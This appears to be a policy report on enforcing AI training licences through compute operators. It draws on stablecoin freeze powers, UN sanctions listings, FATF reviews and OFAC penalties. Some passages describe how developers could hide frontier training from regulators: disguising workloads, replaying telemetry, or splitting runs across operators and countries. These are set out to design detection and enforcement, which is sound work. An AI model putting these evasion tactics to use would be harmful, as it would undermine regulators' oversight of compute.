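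An authority could come closer to blocking by ordering the operator to hold any checkpoints in its own storage and not let the developer copy or delete them. This would work only if the developer had no copy elsewhere. In a common set-up, a full checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights takes up about 14 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transmit in a little over three hours. A developer that expected the authority to act would have sent a copy out long before, and even one that didn't would probably keep backups in another data center.

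Checkpoints make it easier for an operator to be cautious, because it can pause a suspicious job, let the developer save its work, and resume if the developer answers its questions satisfactorily. A mistaken pause wastes chip time, worth $2.4 million a day for 50,000 chips at the price given earlier, but it doesn't destroy the model. The law could require a pause when a licence has expired or a question goes unanswered, and allow checkpoints to be seized only if the developer has lied or had no licence at all.

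### Tokens that an issuer can freeze

Payment stablecoins raise the same problem, because they are valuable and move out of the issuer's reach. A token may change owners many times after the issuer sells it, and most of the later owners are not the issuer's customers.

The GENIUS Act requires stablecoin issuers to have the "technical capabilities, policies, and procedures to block, freeze, and reject" unlawful transactions (quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Under rules that FinCEN and OFAC proposed in April 2026, this duty would extend to the secondary market, where people trade tokens among themselves. Issuers would have to be able to act in that market when needed, but according to the law firm Sidley, they would not have to monitor it.

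Some issuers can already do this through smart contracts, the programs that control the tokens on a blockchain, according to Mondaq's *Treasury proposes anti money laundering and sanctions compliance rules*. FinCEN has not prescribed a method. Issuers would also have to be able to seize, freeze or destroy tokens to comply with a lawful order. WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Requirements* (2026) notes that they would have to do so only if the tokens or the wallet could be identified with "reasonable particularity".

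These details are not yet binding. The OCC finished its stablecoin rule in October 2026 but left sanctions to a separate rulemaking (National Law Review, *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule, Establishing a Federal Framework*, 2026). The Treasury proposed that its rule take effect 12 months after it is final (Morrison Foerster, *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*, 2026).

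An AI licensing law could copy the duty to be able to act by requiring operators to show that they could pause any job within, say, an hour of an order. Inspectors could test this on a job the operator had set up for the purpose. An order should also be reasonably specific about the job, for example by naming its account and cluster. An order to stop "all training by this company" would leave the operator to guess which of a hundred jobs it covered.

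The freeze is harder to copy. A stablecoin issuer can freeze a token anywhere because the token exists only as an entry that the issuer's program controls, whereas a checkpoint, whoever made it, is an ordinary file that will run on any suitable chips.

### Telling training from inference

Compute accounting can show that a customer has used enough computation for a frontier training run, but not that the customer has trained a model. An operator that doubts a customer's description of its work needs workload classification, which infers the type of job from signals other than the customer's code and data.

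Training and inference use the hardware differently. In a large training run, the chips work in step and exchange a lot of data with each other, but little with the internet. During inference, they answer requests as they arrive from outside, so the chips' activity is less regular.

Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that earlier classifiers had reached about 95 percent accuracy at telling AI workloads apart. They thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high for real use, because a false alarm could lead to a report to a regulator. Three studies from 2026 do better, each with a different sensor.

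*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier trained on about 1,400 runs. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. It caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. Five seconds of data were enough for a classifier to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

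In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied what a much slower meter on a whole building's power supply could reveal. Their program looks for the regular rise and fall in power, roughly once a second, as all the chips in a training run compute and then exchange results. Their data came from a simulated data center.

All three also tested disguised jobs.

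| Sensor | Tested on | Ordinary jobs | Hardest disguised jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own readings | Up to 8 chips | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% caught |
| Probe on the chip's power cables | 1 chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Meter on the building's power supply | Simulated data center | At least 96% caught, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% caught over a day, with 0.1% false alarms |

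Rahman and Tajdari's error rates are for 30-second stretches of work, and a day contains 2,880 of those. At a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, a genuine inference job would be mistaken for training about 88 times a day. An operator that paused the job each time would soon lose customers. It should react only to a pattern that lasts for hours, as in the day-long test by Kimpson and colleagues, where an honest data center would set off a false alarm about once in 1,000 days.

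Scale is a bigger worry, because nobody in these studies measured a real cluster of even 100 chips, let alone 50,000. Jobs on large clusters might be easier to identify, because hiding the coordination between chips is difficult. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6 percent of the disguised jobs that ran on several chips. A building may also contain other equipment with a regular cycle, which Kimpson and colleagues say would trigger their detector.

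Disguising a training run slows it down or requires more computation, which helps the operator. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. If the same held for a large run, a 29-day job would take between 41 and 95 days. Kimpson and colleagues found that the only disguise that evaded their detector for long periods required 93 to 267 percent more computation to produce an equally good model, at least in small tests. This extra computation would appear in the operator's accounts, so a developer that disguised its training would reach the threshold sooner.

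*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests both a classifier that learns from examples of training and a detector that is given no such examples. The detector compares the current with recordings of the work the customer declared. It fits a default-deny rule better than the classifier does, because the operator only has to notice that a job differs from what the customer declared, not recognise every way of disguising a training run.

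### Who controls the readings?

A customer that rents chips usually can't change what the operator's own monitoring software reports, so the chip's built-in readings may be good enough. If the operator rents out whole machines and gives the customer control of all the software on them, the operator should check those readings against its own power and network records.

An operator that trains its own models, however, controls both the job and the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that such an operator could report false readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method would then need tamper-resistant hardware. A probe or power meter that belongs to the authority would avoid the problem, but the authority would have to install and guard it. A research division that wants 50,000 of its own company's chips shouldn't audit itself, just as a bank's customers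 can't.

### Jobs that are hard to read

Many cloud customers will want confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the chip hides their code and data even from the operator. The operator can still account for compute by counting chips and hours and measuring electricity, but it can't inspect the code when the other signals are unclear. The same technology might eventually let a customer prove a fact about its job, such as the amount of computation used, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

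When training is spread over several sites, recognising it is easier than counting the total computation used. The sites that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). The chips within each site still have to work together, so a classifier could probably detect training there, but each operator would see only its own share of the computation.

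Some jobs mix training and inference. To teach a model to reason, a developer may have it write many answers to a problem, score them, and adjust the weights to favour the good ones. Writing the answers is inference and can take up most of the chips' time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two kinds of work may become harder to separate as methods change. The law could at least settle how to count such jobs by counting as training any inference that a developer does to train a model.

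Even a perfect count of computation might then mislead the operator. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* discusses o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. Its reasoning training probably took less than 10 percent as much computation as the initial training of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, but o1 did far better on science and mathematics tests. Epoch AI thinks the same computation would have achieved almost nothing if OpenAI had used it for more initial training. A developer could therefore make a large advance with a job well below 10^25 FLOP. If the job started from a model whose training had already used most of that threshold, the declaration of earlier computation would bring it under the licensing rule. Otherwise the operator would have no reason to stop it.

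### Splitting a run among operators

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers deposit smaller amounts to avoid the report. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the customer earned the money honestly. Heim and colleagues use the same word, as do Seferis and Fist, for splitting a training run so that each operator sees a job below the threshold. A developer could use several operators at the same time or move the job from one to the next.

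An AI licensing law should likewise make it an offence to deliberately split a training run to avoid the licence requirement, even if the authority would have approved the run.

The cash rule is a less helpful model for counting compute. A bank adds up a customer's cash for one day and then starts again, whereas a training run's total has to accumulate over months. The bank also counts only its own transactions. If a customer deposits $6,000 at each of two banks, neither has to file the cash report, although either may report the customer if it suspects they split the money to avoid that report.

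Seferis and Fist propose that operators send reports on their large jobs to a central body, with a code in place of the customer's name. The central body would add up each customer's jobs over time. It would also check how much data passed between jobs that ran at the same time, since the parts of one training run normally must share their results. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP at each of three operators. Each job is well under 10^25 FLOP, but together they total 1.2 × 10^25, and the authority can ask the developer to explain.

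This works only if operators report jobs far below the licensing threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest reporting at 10^24 FLOP for a threshold of 10^26, or one hundredth of it. For a threshold of 10^25, the same fraction would be 10^23 FLOP, or about 1,170 chip-days at full capacity. Operators would then have to report the university laboratory that wanted 64 chips for 30 days, which is 1,920 chip-days. Setting the reporting level at one tenth of the threshold would leave the laboratory out, but it would miss a run split into more than ten equal pieces.

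Seferis and Fist base the case for their method on assumptions about operators and have not tested it on real clusters. They expect fewer than ten operators to be capable of frontier training, so there would be few reports and false alarms would be tolerable. They acknowledge that the method would fail if the separate parts of a training run exchanged almost no data. When they wrote, the experiments they knew of had used only four servers with eight chips each. However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* concludes that methods that need little communication have already made splitting a run much more feasible, though it is unclear how likely anyone is to try.

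Pooled reports would still be useful, because a developer needs only several accounts, not a new training method, to move a job from one operator to the next. The reports should go to the authority and not to other operators, because some operators train models themselves and would like to know what their rivals are doing. Every operator would have to use the same code for the same customer, and companies with a common owner should share a code. Otherwise, a developer could set up a new company for each part of the job. Many customers use more than one operator for ordinary reasons, such as price or protection against breakdowns, so a high total should prompt questions before a pause.

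If a developer moved halfway through a run to an operator outside the licensing agreement, that operator would file no reports, and the authority would see what looked like a customer that had stopped training. But the developer has to pay every operator it uses, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* includes forensic accounting among its countermeasures. An investigator could compare what a company had spent on chips with the computation in the reports, and a mismatch might be the only sign of the outside operator.

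## How does a UN sanctions listing become a refusal at a private bank?

Developers could evade an AI licensing agreement in any country that hosted large data centers but didn't make operators check licences. The United Nations has the same problem with sanctions. When the Security Council decides that nobody may do business with a company, every bank in the world should refuse it. But the Council can't give orders to banks, so it relies on the UN's 193 member states to pass the order on, and many of them do so late or not at all.

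### Fifteen countries have to agree

Suppose a government has evidence that a charcoal trading company sends money to Al-Qaida. The government can propose adding the company to the UN sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State. A committee of the 15 countries currently on the Security Council keeps that list.

According to the UN Security Council's *Fact Sheet on Listing*, which describes the 2012 rules, the government sends a detailed statement of its case, covering what the company did, what kind of evidence there is, and any connection with parties already on the list. The government doesn't need a criminal conviction or even a charge, because the sanctions are preventive. It should also give enough detail to identify the company, and it can ask the committee not to reveal that it made the proposal.

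The committee decides by consensus, normally within 10 full working days. Any of its 15 members can therefore stop a listing, whereas only the five permanent members have a veto in the Council. The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* let a member take a deadlocked case to the full Council. A member can also delay a decision without objecting to it. The Haiti committee's rules, for example, let a member place a "hold" on a proposal to get more time (UN Security Council, 2023).

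If all 15 members of the sanctions committee agree, UN staff add the company to the Al-Qaida list and to a consolidated list of everyone under UN sanctions, which the UN publishes in a format that software can read. Within three working days, they also notify the countries where they believe the company is located. Those countries have to try to tell the company.

A party on this list can ask an independent ombudsperson to review its case. If the ombudsperson recommends removal, the name is removed unless all 15 members want to keep it or the case goes to the Council (Central Bank of The Bahamas, 2020). Courts can also intervene. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN list, because he had not had a proper chance to contest it.

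### From the UN to the bank's filter

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. This duty falls on states, not banks, and states turn UN listings into law in different ways.

- In Australia and Britain, the law refers to the UN's list as it stands from day to day, so a new name has legal effect at once.
- In Pakistan, the foreign ministry issues an order when the UN changes the list.
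- In the European Union, the European Commission has to add the name to an EU regulation. This has sometimes taken weeks, and some member states freeze assets under their own law in the meantime.
- In the United States, OFAC has to put the name on the SDN List under American law. Until it does, the UN listing alone doesn't oblige the pump dealer's bank to stop a payment to the charcoal company.

Somebody also has to tell the banks that the list has changed. When the Al-Qaida committee removed two entries on 3 March 2022, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas (2022) announced this in a notice with the UN's press release and links to the lists. A bank that gets such a notice about the charcoal company loads the new list into its filter. The next payment to the company sets off an alert, and an employee can refuse the payment.

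FATF (2022) found that only 34 percent of the 59 countries and territories it reviewed put UN listings connected with weapons of mass destruction into effect without delay. In many of the others, the main obstacle was that no law allowed it.

### How FATF grades governments

FATF, whose Recommendation 13 covers correspondent banks, puts much of the pressure on slow governments. Its Recommendation 6 requires countries to freeze the assets of listed terrorists and their backers, and Recommendation 7 does the same for parties listed over weapons of mass destruction. Countries have to act "without delay", which FATF defines as ideally within hours of the UN's decision.

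FATF and nine regional bodies check this through mutual evaluations, in which experts from other countries review a government's laws and how well they work. The experts rate the laws from compliant to non-compliant, and rate the results as high, substantial, moderate or low in 11 areas called Immediate Outcomes. Immediate Outcome 10 covers sanctions against terrorists and the protection of charities from abuse, and Outcome 11 covers sanctions related to weapons. A moderate rating means the country needs "major improvements", according to the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission.

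By April 2025 reviewers had assessed 194 countries and territories. FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) gives the totals for the weapons listings:

| | Countries and territories |
|---|---|
| Law fully compliant with Recommendation 7 | 26 (13%) |
| Law largely compliant | 79 (41%) |
| Law partially compliant or non-compliant | 89 (46%) |
| Results high or substantial (Immediate Outcome 11) | 16% |

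More than half of the countries assessed had a reasonably good law, but only about one in six could show that it worked. Among FATF's own members, 45 percent were rated at least "substantial" for effectiveness, compared with 10 percent of other countries.

The individual ratings that FATF (2025) published in January 2025 show how far laws and results can differ.

| Country | Law on terrorism listings | Results | Law on weapons listings | Results |
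|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Compliant | Moderate | Compliant | Substantial |
| Austria | Partially compliant | Moderate | Partially compliant | Substantial |
| Canada | Largely compliant | Substantial | Largely compliant | Moderate |
| Argentina | Partially compliant | Moderate | Non-compliant | Low |
| Botswana | Largely compliant | Low | Largely compliant | Low |

Australia, where UN listings take effect at once, got top marks for both its sanctions laws but only a moderate rating for its results on terrorism. Austria got a better rating for its results on weapons listings than for its law, possibly because many banks load the UN's list directly without waiting for their government.

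Botswana's law was non-compliant on both kinds of listing in 2017 and largely compliant by December 2020. Its rating for results is still low, but that rating dates from 2017 because the follow-up reviews updated only the ratings for laws. Across all 40 of FATF's Recommendations, the share of countries with satisfactory laws also rose, from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent about ten years later. FATF still complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach and pay little attention to results. Peer review seems to be good at getting laws passed, but there is much less evidence that it changes what banks do.

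FATF has tried to fix this in a new round of evaluations, whose first reports came out in December 2025. Reviewers will return about every six years, and each country gets a short list of priority improvements to make within three years. If a country doesn't make them in time, FATF sends a high-level mission and issues a public statement. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, last updated in June 2026, lists the new results separately because the reviewers use a revised method.

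### Public lists of failing countries

FATF also publishes a "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses and have agreed to fix them under its monitoring. The June 2026 edition includes a country whose remaining tasks concern penalties for breaching this kind of sanction (FATF, 2026).

FATF's second list is for the worst cases. FATF (2025) calls on all countries to make their banks check customers and payments from these listed countries more closely, and sometimes to take stronger measures. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on the list, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF maintains its call for action on Iran, North Korea and Myanmar*.

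Pakistan was on FATF's grey list from 2018 to 2022. The Government of Pakistan's *Message from the Foreign Minister* (2019) introduces detailed guidelines for carrying out UN terrorism listings and refers to both the UN committee and FATF. The timing suggests the grey list had some effect, though Pakistan had other reasons to act and its UN duties were much older.

### Where the order gets lost

In 2022 FATF found that only 10 percent of countries supervised banks and other regulated businesses effectively. It gave 97 percent of the 120 countries it had assessed by then a low or moderate rating for getting private companies to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing.

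In more than two-thirds of the countries FATF sampled, financial institutions had at least a medium understanding of their duties under the weapons sanctions. Estate agents, lawyers, accountants and similar businesses outside finance did worse, and their understanding was poor or unclear in 70 percent of cases. Compute operators would start in much the same position as these businesses, with no long history of bank-style supervision.

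Better supervision of banks may not be enough either. Wahl, in *MONEYVAL*, summarises a report on 33 mostly European jurisdictions, which in 2024 supervised financial institutions well but were still weak at carrying out targeted sanctions. One possible reason is that different offices are responsible for the two tasks. A foreign ministry may receive the UN's notice, a finance ministry may draft the order, and several regulators may each have to tell the companies they supervise. In a country with large data centers, the officials who know about the chips might work in an energy or trade ministry that has never handled a UN listing.

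According to FATF, countries also have no common definition of financing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and this hinders cooperation. FATF recommends adding an official definition to its own glossary within five years. A licensing agreement would need to define a frontier training run, including how to count runs split between countries, before enforcement began.

### The North Korea panel

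From 2009 to 2024, a UN panel of experts investigated how North Korea evaded sanctions. It traced ships, front companies and bank accounts, and suggested names for the list. In March 2024, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted to extend the panel's mandate and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the extension. The panel closed at the end of April.

The sanctions stayed in force because lifting them would have taken a separate decision, so banks still have to refuse the North Korean parties on the list. But the list goes out of date when companies change their names and owners, and the Council no longer has its own investigators to find the new names and owners. WorldECR's *FATF warns of global gaps in controls against proliferation financing* (2025) reports FATF's view that the panel's end makes the threat harder to understand. FATF still considers North Korea the most serious case and blames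 it for the theft of $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange ByBit in February 2025.

In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team. It can publish its findings, but it doesn't report to the Council as a UN body, and Russia and China can dismiss its reports as the work of North Korea's opponents.

### Two answers on Iran

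In 2015 the Security Council lifted most UN sanctions on Iran as part of an agreement to limit its nuclear program. It also set up an unusual way to restore them. If a party to the agreement complained that Iran was seriously breaking it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Because the vote was on keeping them lifted, a permanent member could use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block their return.

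Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint on 28 August 2025. In September only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a proposal by Russia and China to wait six months also failed. The three European governments and the United States therefore say that the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia, China and Iran say that the complaint was invalid and that the sanctions never came back.

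Banks now get opposite instructions from different governments. The EU and Britain wrote the restored sanctions into their own law within days, while Russia and China refuse to recognise them. A company on the restored list could have its payment refused in Frankfurt and accepted in Shanghai, with each bank following its own government's position.

The restored sanctions on Iran would also be hard to keep up to date. The committee that oversees them decides by consensus under the *Guidelines of the Security Council Committee Established Pursuant to UNSC Resolution 1737*, so Russia or China could block every new name.

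FATF's call for closer checks on Iran doesn't depend on the Security Council, and FATF (2026) updated its statement on the country in February. But FATF has political problems too. China is a member, and Russia's membership has been suspended since February 2023 (FATF, *Fourth round ratings*).

### What an AI licence register would need

If a licence register worked like the UN's lists, the operator would often learn of changes too late. Suppose the authority decides to withdraw the licence for a run on 50,000 chips. If a ministry took five days to pass the decision on, the run would perform another 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier, which is most of the 10^25 threshold. If a committee had first taken 10 working days (14 calendar days) to decide, the run would have performed about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in that time as well.

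The agreement should therefore let a small technical office suspend a licence at once and have the members review the suspension afterwards. The office should have guaranteed funding and a permanent mandate, so that no single country can close it the way Russia closed the North Korea panel.

The agreement should also make one record authoritative. Each entry would carry a version number and the time of the last change, and operators would follow the published entry until the office changed it, even if governments were arguing about it, as they are about whether the restored sanctions on Iran exist. This rule can't force a government to accept a result it dislikes, but it would remove honest doubt about what operators have to do.

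The office should send changes directly to operators in a format their software can read. Regulators would get the same feed, but operators wouldn't have to wait for them to write a notice. The agreement could require operators to confirm suspensions and withdrawals within an hour, and new licences within a day.

The feed has no legal force by itself. Each country with large data centers would need a law that refers to the register as it stands at any moment, as Australia's and Britain's laws do for UN listings. Parliament would then have to act only once. Where the constitution doesn't allow this, the government could issue an emergency order that lasts until parliament or a minister confirms the change.

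Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global register of chips, which would show when a country's data centers had become large enough that it needed a licensing law. Without the register, a developer could move to a country that had only recently imported its chips and had no such law yet.

Peer review would be the last part. Like FATF, reviewers could rate a country's laws and results separately, but they should test the results directly by timing how long operators take to pause a test job. They should also visit every year or two, because an operator can build a new data center and replace many of its chips in the six years between FATF's visits. A country that kept failing could go on a public list, and chip sellers in the other countries would then have to ask its data centers more questions or stop supplying them.

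Egan and Heim wanted the US Commerce Department to build up the staff to design and run their scheme. Other governments would need such staff too, because a reviewer can't do much if nobody at the ministry understands a training run.

### Few host countries, but some of them have vetoes

FATF's network has 205 members, most of which lack the chips to train a frontier model. In a 2025 dataset that covered only part of the world's capacity, Epoch AI found about three-quarters of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. An agreement among perhaps twenty countries could cover nearly all the places where a frontier run is possible, and reviewers could visit all of them every year.

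But the two countries that matter most are also permanent members of the Security Council, and they have very different records on UN listings. FATF gave the United States its highest rating for results on both terrorism and weapons sanctions in 2016, and gave China its lowest on both in 2019.

A veto on a UN listing leaves banks free to go on serving the company, but a veto on an AI licence would prohibit the training run. The United States and China could each block all of the other's runs. If withdrawing a licence also took consensus, each could stop its own developers from losing their licences after a serious breach.

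One way around the second problem would be to adapt the procedure used for Iran. Licences would lapse after, say, 90 days unless the members voted to renew them, so no country could keep a bad licence in force with a veto. But a single country could then end any licence by blocking its renewal. It would be better to decide on licences by a large majority, with no country voting on its own developers, though the United States and China might refuse to join on those terms.

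A Security Council resolution could bind all UN members at once, including countries that hadn't signed anything, but it would give a veto to Russia, which has far fewer AI chips than the United States or China. A treaty among the host countries would avoid that veto and could include large hosts that have no permanent seat on the Council. It would still need both the United States and China, because either could make the register useless by telling its operators to ignore it.

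## What makes banks comply, and would it work on compute operators?

Once a country has made a licence register binding, its compute operators need a reason to obey it, because turning away an unlicensed developer may lose them a $144 million order. Banks also lose business when they refuse payments. They comply partly because OFAC can penalise them and partly because of several other pressures, only some of which apply to compute operators.

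### Liability without fault

OFAC can penalise companies that broke the rules unknowingly, which lawyers call strict liability. Criminal cases are harder to bring because prosecutors have to prove that the violation was wilful, as Friling Law's *OFAC Enforcement* (2026) explains. The maximum prison sentence under the main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), is 20 years.

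Few civil violations end in a fine. OFAC's Enforcement Guidelines, in eCFR's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations*, also let it close a case, send a cautionary letter, or issue a finding of violation without a penalty. In 2025 OFAC reached 11 settlements and issued three penalty notices, according to Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*. A settlement doesn't establish that a violation occurred, so OFAC calls the conduct an "apparent violation".

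The main argument for strict liability is that a bank gains nothing by staying ignorant. The main objection is that a careful bank can still be liable, so it may drop any customer who looks risky. For an AI licence, strict liability would be appropriate for an operator that never looked up the licence number, since the operator fully controls that step, but harsh on one that checked everything and missed a well-disguised training run.

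### Four kinds of case

OFAC calculates a base penalty for each violation from the answers to two questions.

The first is whether the case is egregious. OFAC's director or deputy director decides this, based mainly on whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly and whether its managers knew, or should have known, what was happening.

The second is whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily. To get credit, it has to tell OFAC before any government agency finds out, or at the same time. It gets no credit if another company blocked or rejected a payment in the same series and reported it, even if that report arrived after its own. Several banks usually handle a cross-border payment, so a bank that stays silent risks being reported by one of the others. An operator could stay silent with less risk, because often nobody else can see the training run.

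Suppose a bank has processed 200 payments of $40,000 each, $8 million in total, for a company on the SDN List. OFAC can charge at most $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for one violation of IEEPA. Twice $40,000 is $80,000, so the maximum here is $377,700 per payment. OFAC uses a schedule of lower amounts for ordinary cases, and *Appendix A to Part 501* counts a payment between $25,000 and $50,000 as $50,000.

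| Type of case | Base penalty per violation | Total for the 200 payments | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, disclosed | Half the payment, up to $188,850 | $4 million | TradeStation |
| Not egregious, not disclosed | The schedule amount, up to $377,700 | $10 million | Bank of America |
| Egregious, disclosed | Half the statutory maximum | $37.77 million | Extreme Networks |
| Egregious, not disclosed | The statutory maximum | $75.54 million | Adani Enterprises |

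The worst case costs the bank about 19 times as much as the best. OFAC then adjusts the base penalty. It generally takes off up to 25 percent for a first violation, and 25 to 40 percent if a company that didn't disclose the violation cooperates substantially. Cooperation alone could reduce $75.54 million to about $45 million. A good compliance program can lower the penalty further.

OFAC moved its penalty rules into a new part of the regulations in September 2026 but kept the maximum penalty at $377,700, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Creates Unified Sanctions Penalties Regulations*. The maximum normally rises with inflation each year. It didn't in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price data that the law requires, according to White House budget director Russell Vought's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026).

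The 2026 cases suggest that disclosing violations can greatly reduce the penalty. TradeStation, a Florida brokerage, paid $1.11 million for 481 violations it had disclosed, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). Bank of America paid $11.66 million for 475 violations, most of which it hadn't disclosed. The transactions may have differed in size, so disclosure probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Legal 500's *U.S. Government Continues To Signal Sanctions Enforcement As A Priority* (2026) reports that Bank of America had been slow to update its watchlists and had failed to prioritise alerts properly.

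Extreme Networks, which makes networking equipment, disclosed nine egregious violations of its own. The payments described in Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) total $1,529,685, exactly 10 percent less than half the statutory maximum for nine violations. The Justice Department thought the disclosure came too late because a news publication was about to reveal the story, but OFAC accepted it as voluntary.

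### One violation or 72 million?

The base penalty depends on the number of violations. An egregious, undisclosed payment of $40,000 has a base penalty of $377,700. If the bank had sent the same money as 40 payments of $1,000, the base penalty would be $15.1 million.

Payments are easier to count than violations by a compute operator. If an operator rents 50,000 chips to an unlicensed developer for 60 days, it might have committed one violation (the run), 60 (the days) or 72 million (the chip-hours). The table applies OFAC's formulas to the $144 million order under each count.

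| Unit | Value of one unit | Not egregious, disclosed | Not egregious, not disclosed | Egregious, not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | $144 million | $188,850 | $377,700 | $288 million |
| Day | $2.4 million | $11.3 million | $22.7 million | $288 million |
| Chip-hour | $2 | $72 million | $72 billion | $27 trillion |

In the egregious case, it doesn't matter whether OFAC counts runs or days, because twice the value of the order is $288 million either way. In the ordinary undisclosed case, the penalty is 60 times higher if OFAC counts days. If OFAC counts runs, the operator owes less than it charges for four hours' use of the chips and could treat the penalty as a business expense. Counting chip-hours instead gives absurd results.

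OFAC has had to decide what counts as one violation in other cases involving continuing services. Exodus, which makes digital wallets, settled for $3.1 million over 254 apparent violations, one for each time its staff helped a user in Iran (Mondaq's *OFAC Settlement With Blockchain Wallet Provider Spotlights Sanctions Risks*). In another case, an American helped run four Syrian property companies for four years, and OFAC counted 20 violations. For IMG Academy, a sports school, OFAC counted both the enrolment agreements and the payments made under them, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

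OFAC seems to count separate acts as separate violations when it can find them. A compute operator that signs one contract and collects two monthly payments might have committed three violations, a number that has little to do with how much training the developer did.

The guidelines do count by time when a company doesn't answer OFAC's demand for information. OFAC can then impose a new penalty every month. Pegasus, a freight company, failed to answer a subpoena fully for six months and settled six apparent reporting violations in October 2026. An AI licensing law could make each day of an unlicensed run a separate violation, so that an operator that discovered such a run would save money by stopping it immediately.

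An operator that trained its own model without a licence would have no customer to invoice, so the run would have no clear price. OFAC's guidelines suggest a way to value it, because they let OFAC use a service's market value in such cases. On that basis, the run would also be worth $144 million. The finished model could be worth far more, so even a penalty of twice the run's value might not deter the operator.

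### BNP Paribas, GVA Capital and Adani

BNP Paribas, the French bank, pleaded guilty in 2014 and agreed to pay American authorities almost $9 billion. Over about eight years, it had moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for sanctioned clients, mostly in Sudan. Some of its compliance staff had raised concerns about the Sudanese business. Others gave way because the clients were valuable, and one wrote that compliance did not want to stand in the way. New York's financial regulator also suspended some of the bank's dollar clearing for a year and required it to part with several senior employees.

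GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, was much smaller. OFAC found that the firm had managed an investment for Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire, while knowing he was under sanctions. The firm dealt with him through his nephew and didn't fully answer OFAC's subpoena. In 2025 OFAC imposed the statutory maximum penalty of $215,988,868 (Torres Trade Law, *OFAC Enforcement Spotlight*, 2025). That penalty made up about 81 percent of OFAC's penalties for the year by value, so annual totals are a poor guide to how strictly OFAC treats most companies.

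The most useful 2026 case for a compute operator is that of Adani Enterprises, an Indian company that bought liquefied petroleum gas from a Dubai trader who said it came from Oman and Iraq. Adani checked the trader, the ships and their operators against the SDN List and found no matches, and none was under sanctions at the time. The shipping documents didn't mention Iran either, according to Mondaq's *Ignoring Red Flags Results In $275M Penalty*.

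But other companies had warned Adani that the gas might be Iranian, and neither the price nor the supposed origin made commercial sense. Adani didn't investigate further. OFAC considered this reckless and treated the case as egregious. Adani agreed to pay $275 million, more than 70 percent of the statutory maximum, to settle the case, which covered 32 payments worth $192 million.

A compute operator could make roughly the same mistake as Adani if a customer wanted 50,000 chips for inference but insisted on one fast network, and the operator only checked the customer's name against the lists.

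The Adani case also shows that American penalties can reach foreign companies. Adani, its supplier and the gas were all outside the United States, but OFAC had jurisdiction because Adani caused US banks to process its dollar payments (OFAC, 2026). Sidley's *Office of Foreign Assets Control Stresses Thorough U.S. Sanctions Diligence* (2026) notes that the settlement was OFAC's largest since 2023, despite the limited American connection.

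### Do penalties change what banks do?

The best-known early evidence comes from money-laundering rules. The Bank Secrecy Act has required American banks to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s, but many largely ignored the requirement at first. In February 1985 the First National Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash shipments to and from foreign banks, and paid a $500,000 fine. Dozens of other banks then admitted to the Treasury that they had also failed to file reports. By the end of the decade, banks were filing several times as many reports as before.

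The fine was tiny for a large bank, so its size can't explain much of the later increase. Other banks probably reacted more to the criminal conviction, the bad publicity and the sudden evidence that the government was checking. Congress also made money laundering a separate crime in 1986, so it is hard to say how much of the increase was due to the Boston case.

A threat against foreign banks had a faster effect. In December 2023 President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury cut foreign banks off from their accounts at American banks if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Such measures are called secondary sanctions because they punish foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party even when no American or dollar is involved.

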